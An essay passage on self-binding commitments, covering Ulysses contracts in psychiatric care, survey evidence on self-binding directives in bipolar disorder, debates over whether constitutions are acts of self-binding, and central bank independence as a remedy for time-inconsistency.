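The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. He repeats the question in an essay adapted from the University of Oxford's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, which he gave in November 2025. His subject was when self-imposed constraints make people freer and when they become a form of domination.

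Ulysses' crew have a fairly easy decision because he has told them what he will do and what will cause it, the song will soon be over, and what he begs for would kill him. Mao's aide had also been warned and knew the cause, but Mao might sensibly have wanted to invite a table tennis team. Rational choice theory is little help in such a case. Verbeek points out that if Ulysses' preferences have merely changed, the orthodox theory implies that he would be rational to give in to the Sirens, because that is what he most wants at the time. The theory can be used to work out what is rational given his earlier preferences or his later ones, but not which preferences the crew should follow.

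Schelling began one of the Tanner Lectures with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost his leg to the whale, and the blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab begs for mercy while his men hold him down, and hardly anyone watching thinks they should let go. He had given them no earlier order, so their authority can't come from precommitment. It seems to come from the fact that he will be glad of it afterwards. Elster denied that later approval justifies an upbringing, because the upbringing may have produced the approval. Ahab's approval is better evidence, because the iron doesn't change what he values.

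Psychiatric patients are a harder case. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the story of J.S., a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia. His medication relieved his psychosis but caused uncontrollable movements of his legs, arms and tongue. In 1982 he consented in writing to an experimental treatment that might reduce them. He first had to stop taking all his drugs, and when he did, the psychosis returned and he refused the treatment. The dilemma is whether the consent he gave when he was well should overrule that refusal. Holding him to it would have broken a basic rule of research ethics, which normally lets participants withdraw at any time.

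In the same year, Dresser published *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists*, a legal and policy analysis of contracts in which patients agree in advance to be committed. These contracts are now called Ulysses contracts or self-binding directives. They differ from most advance directives because, as Bell observes in *Thwarting the diseased will*, they are meant to thwart a person's expected wishes, not realise them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* states that patients can't revoke them in the circumstances for which they wrote them. It adds that German law makes ordinary psychiatric directives binding but has no explicit provision for self-binding ones. The Netherlands has had such a provision since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). Dresser cites evidence that few Dutch patients use it.

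Much of the dispute is about patients who refuse treatment while they are still legally competent. Some legal scholars whom Dresser cites hold that a competent person should always be able to revoke the contract. But a patient may want help at the start of an episode, before she loses competence. Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, answer that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who passes the usual test when she refuses may still be less competent than she was when she signed. However, this could also be true of anyone who is tired or upset. Standing and Lawlor limit their argument to people with severe episodic illness who have spiralled and relapsed before, and who can therefore base their predictions about themselves on past episodes.

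Another proposal treats the refusal as evidence of incapacity. That would make the contract nearly impossible to leave, because any attempt to leave it would count against the patient. It seems better to let a refusal trigger an assessment, as others have suggested. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* lists further safeguards, including a time limit, access to the courts, and a right to revoke the contract at any time except during a relapse as the contract defines it. Like the two weeks in Denver, that last rule lets people withdraw from the commitment, but not while they are in the state it was meant to guard against.

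There is some evidence that planning ahead helps. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* describes two meta-analyses in which advance directives and crisis plans reduced involuntary admissions by 25 and 23 per cent. These results cover a wider range of documents than self-binding directives, so the benefit may come from making a plan together rather than from being held to it. According to the same article, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared studies from three European countries and found that the people involved shared few or none of ethicists' worries about increased coercion or about whether the past and present selves are the same person.

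The largest survey of patients supports the same conclusion. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 932 people with the condition, reached through a British charity. Of these, 719 (77 per cent) thought self-binding directives were a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against. The paper also examined the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89 per cent said illness distorted their thinking. Among the 65 opponents, 40 per cent said their thinking when unwell was still valid, and about half had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date.

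These figures probably overstate support. Only 5.61 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question opened with the remark that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly recorded the views people hold when well, not those they hold when ill. Still, about a third of those who gave reasons had been detained involuntarily at least once, so they knew both states from experience. The proportion was higher among supporters (36 per cent) than among opponents (25 per cent).

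One opponent sided with the manic self even while calm. This person was happy and productive when manic and did the most damage when severely depressed, so they might have accepted a directive that covered only depression. But they expected a psychiatrist to insist on covering mania as well.

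## Are constitutions acts of self-binding?

Many writers have compared constitutions to Ulysses' ropes, although a constitution restricts millions of people, most of whom had no part in writing it, while a self-binding directive restricts only the patient who signs it. Elster opens his chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* with an early example from the philosopher Spinoza, who wrote that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, but that even those kings could not repeal an established law. Spinoza proposed treating a state's fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees. Ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are then still obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up.

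Spinoza's comparison works fairly well because a king is one man, who can give an order today and the opposite one tomorrow. Later writers put a whole people in the king's place. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote of Peter sober binding Peter drunk. In 1871, the American senator John Potter Stockton described constitutions as chains that men put on while sane to avoid killing themselves in a frenzy.

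In 1979, Elster made a similar suggestion about elections. He expected policy to be "incontinent, vacillating and inefficient" if citizens voted on every issue or could recall their representatives at any time. Voters who elect representatives for a fixed period might be protecting themselves from their own impulsiveness. He also mentioned a proposal to hold elections at random intervals, so that politicians could not save their popular measures for the end of a term. This would bind both voters and politicians. But he already had doubts about calling this self-binding, because each generation wants to bind the next without being bound by the last.

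### Holmes's defence

The political theorist Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people now. He answered that people can't decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding. If the procedure were open to change at every vote, the losers could always demand a different one. Holmes compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict speakers but also make speech possible.

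This argument doesn't depend on anyone being weak or impassioned. Kis (2009) points out in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* that even perfectly rational citizens would need a fixed procedure, because they have different interests and opinions. The argument is a good defence of rules about voting and holding office, but a bill of rights also forbids particular decisions, and people can vote without one. Waldron replied to Holmes that choosing a procedure is not precommitment, since it leaves every decision open. Kis thinks this goes too far, because some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions. People can therefore choose a procedure partly to prevent bad decisions, without knowing in advance what those will be.

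Holmes himself later identified a more serious problem with the analogy. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes (2012) observes that Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew when he asked for the ropes, whereas farmers scattered along the Atlantic coast could not give orders as a people until they had rules for making decisions. But if those rules first made them capable of acting together, no earlier collective self could have bound itself. Holmes's defence is therefore better at showing why people benefit from a constitution than at showing that they bound themselves with one.

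### Why Elster changed his mind

In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster says that a remark by his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, influenced him a great deal: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought Seip had overstated the point but was closer to the truth than people who see constitution-making mainly as self-binding.

Elster takes his example from the French Revolution. He recounts in *Ulises revisitado* that Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles in July 1789, while the constituent assembly was meeting there, and in September ordered a regiment in Flanders to march on Paris. These threats led to the uprisings of July and October, and the assembly won. Its constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature without its consent. The constitution gave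 the king a veto, but he had no veto over its contents, so the assembly was binding him and not itself.

A majority can also bind its successors. Suppose that 51 per cent of an assembly favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority soon. If they can write those rights into the constitution by a simple majority, and require a two-thirds vote to remove them, a later majority of 60 per cent will not be able to do so. The 51 per cent have used a temporary advantage to win future votes that they would otherwise lose.

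Elster later rejected his own claim that voters bind themselves by setting fixed terms for their representatives, writing, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." Fixed terms may well protect voters from their impulses, but if voters lost the power to recall their representatives at will, the representatives' motives probably explain the loss better than the voters' do. Elster had inferred the purpose of fixed terms from their benefit to voters, though he criticized others for this kind of inference in the same book.

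The effects of amendment rules are also easy to mistake for their purposes. Under simple majority rule, a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A threshold of 64 per cent prevents such cycles under fairly weak assumptions about voters' preferences, but Elster is certain that nobody introduced supermajorities for that purpose. In Norway, one parliament must propose an amendment and another must adopt it. This delay could counteract hyperbolic discounting, but he knows of no constitution-maker who gave that as a reason.

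He also came to think that a society is divided differently from a person. One part of a person can plan for the long term and restrain the others, but society "has neither an ego nor an id" (quoted in Rothwell). Educated elites used to see themselves as the part that should restrain everyone else. Elster replies that no group has a standing claim to represent everyone's long-term interest, and that groups usually make this claim opportunistically. The contrast with individuals is less sharp than he makes it, since it can also be hard to say which of a patient's selves should rule. But the patient is deciding for her own later self, while a founding majority also decides for people who disagreed with it.

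Societies also differ from individuals in that almost nobody outside them can hold them to their commitments. Someone who inherits money can buy a certificate that his bank won't let him cash for a year. A society has no equivalent of that bank, except perhaps an international lender such as the International Monetary Fund. It can usually amend its constitution, and India's parliament has regularly done so after the supreme court struck down its laws. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law puts certain principles beyond amendment, but Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) points out in *Institutional commitments and democracy* that Article 79 can itself be amended.

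Stricter constitutional limits could be dangerous. Elster recalls that George Mason, a delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, had a "mortal hatred" of paper money but would not ban it, because America could not have fought its last war without it. But if a constitution allows exceptions for emergencies, people can invent an emergency, as Coleridge did to get into the druggist's shop.

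In later work, Elster also questioned whether constitution-makers are any calmer than the people they restrain. Societies tend to write constitutions in a crisis. Elster describes the French framers of 1789 as "drunk with disinterestedness", and quotes one of them, the comte de Clermont-Tonnerre, who thought that calm times were the wrong times for uniform measures. Such assemblies also don't readily accept limits on themselves. Elster says in *Design Processes* that they believe themselves omnipotent once they exist. Founders may therefore not fit Hayek's image of a sober Peter binding a drunk one. Their constitutions may still be good, since Elster accepts that enthusiasm can produce admirable aims, but there is one less reason to trust the founders over their successors.

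### What he still accepted

Elster still thinks a constitution can bind the people who make it. In 1989 and 1990, Hungary's constituent assembly created a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's laws, and Elster calls this an explicit act of self-binding. It meets his test because the assembly meant to restrict its own members as well as their successors. In 1991, by contrast, Romania's assembly provided a way to overturn its constitutional court's decisions.

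A constitution can also be self-binding in a looser sense, when founders adopt a rule that later generations would welcome for themselves. Stability is a plausible example, because people can plan and invest further ahead if a passing majority cannot rewrite their basic rights. Elster thinks having some stable constitution matters more than having any particular one.

A rule's benefits may also explain why people keep it, even if they adopted it for other reasons. Elster mentions the changing justifications for having two legislative chambers. James Madison expected the American Senate to act more coolly than the popular house. In Paris, Jean-Joseph Mounier warned that a single chamber might, in a moment of enthusiasm, increase a victorious king's power, or in difficult times give him a dictatorship that would become permanent. A country whose upper house began as an aristocratic privilege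 could keep it for this cooling effect, but showing this would require evidence that the people who kept the chamber valued the delay it caused.

Independent central banks are a remedy for strategic time-inconsistency, in which a government has reason to make a promise but later has reason to break it. Unions and employers first agree on wages, and the government then decides how much money to create. If unions and employers expected no inflation, the government can raise prices, which lowers real wages and creates jobs. But they can foresee this, so they do not believe a promise of zero inflation and agree on higher wages.

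Suppose each percentage point of inflation above what wage-setters expected creates jobs that the government values at 4 units, and inflation of *x* per cent does *x*²/2 units of harm. Once wages are set, the government's best choice is 4 per cent inflation, whatever wage-setters expected, because each increase up to that point brings more benefit than harm.

| Inflation expected | Actual inflation | Value of change in jobs | Harm from inflation | Net result |
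|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| 4% | 0% | −16 | 0 | −16 |

The government would most like to promise zero inflation, be believed, and then inflate. Since nobody believes the promise, the government ends up with 4 per cent inflation, no extra jobs and a result of −8. If it hands the decision to a central bank that cares only about stable prices, wage-setters expect zero inflation and get it, and the result is 0. This argument applies even if ministers are not weak-willed and care only about the public interest.

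The bank has to be independent of the government, which creates risks. Elster worries that bankers might stick to a disastrous policy and suggests letting a supermajority in parliament dismiss them. Sánchez-Cuenca sees a trade-off, in which giving the bank more independence makes people more likely to believe the promise but also makes it easier for the bank to use its power against the politicians who granted it. He rejects the economic case for independence and argues that taking such decisions out of electoral politics impoverishes democracy.

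### Binding oneself in order to bind others

Seip assumed that people in politics bind others instead of themselves. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro replied in 2002 that people who bargain over a constitution bind themselves in order to bind others. Suppose two parties each fear what the other would do in office. Each would like to restrict only its rival, but the rival won't agree, so both accept limits that will apply to whoever wins. This fits a negotiated constitution but not the ban on royal troops, because the king was not a party to any bargain. Elster has little reason to exclude negotiated limits from self-binding, since he already includes a general who burns his bridges to influence an enemy.

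How far the bargainers bind themselves depends on the rule. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a religious government that writes a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution. The government gives up its power to repeal the ban easily, but the ban restricts only shopkeepers. A government that writes in a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms also restricts its own actions. Shapiro's reply works best for rules of the second kind, such as limits on what any government may do to its opponents.

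Shapiro also argued that Elster confuses causal binding with normative binding. The ropes hold Ulysses whatever he thinks of them, whereas a constitutional rule gives an official a duty that applies even when she could get away with breaking it. On Shapiro's account, officials who accept a rule treat what it forbids as ruled out, rather than deciding each time whether to follow it. If enough officials accept the constitution, it can shape what they do without anyone outside society to enforce it.

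The account is weak in the cases where a constitution matters most, because officials who badly want to break a rule can stop accepting it. In 1962, Charles de Gaulle wanted the French to elect their president directly. He bypassed the constitution's amendment procedures and called a referendum under an article that most legal experts thought did not apply. Voters approved the change, and it became part of the constitution. Officials' acceptance of a rule resembles the private resolutions that Elster refused to count as self-binding, though it is somewhat sturdier, because a president who breaks a rule also has to reckon with judges, soldiers and civil servants who may still accept it. But a judge who accepts rules written two centuries ago did not bind herself by writing them.

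Elster's objection that constitutions make change difficult but not impossible is weaker than it looks, because under his 1979 conditions, making an act less attractive could count as binding, as when a smoker tells her friends she is quitting. Rothwell extends this to constitutions. On this reasoning, a two-thirds rule binds a parliament because a bare majority can no longer change the law. Elster also counts the Denver doctors' letters as precommitment, although the doctors could still take cocaine. His objection that nothing outside society enforces the bond is harder to answer, but it applies to society as a whole. A constitutional court is outside the parliament it restrains, so Hungary's assembly could bind itself.

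### Courts and the drinker's friend

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron objects to giving courts this role. In his example, a drinker gives a friend his car keys. If the drinker's baby falls ill and everyone else at the party is drunk or has no licence, the friend must judge whether to keep the keys. Ulysses' crew did not need to judge anything, because he had told them exactly what to do. A court that applies a phrase such as "cruel punishment" is more like the friend, since it must decide what the words require. Waldron concludes that a people who leave this to judges are no longer just carrying out their own earlier decision.

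Rothwell answers that a device can turn out badly and still be a precommitment. The drinker asked his friend to keep the keys, and perhaps he should have thought about the baby. This is convincing about the drinker, but he chose his friend and gave the instruction himself, while most citizens neither chose nor instructed their judges. Kis has a better reply. Elected representatives also use their own judgement instead of following exact instructions, and Waldron does not think this makes them incompatible with self-government. One difference is that voters can remove their representatives at the next election.

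Waldron also denies that citizens suffer from anything like Ulysses' weakness. When a later majority wants to change a right, it is usually because opinion has shifted among people who disagree in good faith about which rights there should be, not because the majority is in a frenzy. There is no reason to assume that the founders' majority was more clear-headed than today's. A delay would be enough to guard against a real panic, and it would still leave the decision to the majority.

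This supports Elster's claim that society has no governing part and also limits the exceptions he allows. Hungary's assembly bound itself in 1990, but as elections replaced its members, the same court increasingly restrained people who had never agreed to it. Waldron's argument is weaker when a majority wants to take rights away from a minority. Kis holds that a community that systematically violates some members' rights is not governing itself, because one group is ruling another. A rule that prevents this could protect self-government even if the present majority never chose it.

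### Commitments that nobody chose

Rothwell thinks both sides wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed, which she calls the agent-dependent condition. Defenders of the analogy try to show that the people somehow chose their constitution, and critics reply that they did not. She describes commitments as the limits within which people make choices, and holds that people can have them without having chosen them. She therefore thinks present-day citizens can be committed to a constitution they inherited. She accepts that this is undemocratic, and says "that's quite the point of a constitution".

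If she is right, constitutions may still be commitments even though they bind others, but that fact still counts against calling them self-binding. If a commitment need not be self-imposed, Louis XVI could count as committed to keeping his troops 59 kilometres away, and the rowers as committed to not hearing the Sirens. Someone might use the word that way, but it would then cover both Ulysses, who asked to be tied up, and the rowers, whose ears he plugged.

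Rothwell criticizes Elster for treating the conditions of individual self-binding as the limits of commitment in general. But she also says he never set out to give a general theory of commitment. He wanted to know how people who distrust their future selves can act rationally, and for that purpose it matters who imposed the restriction and why.
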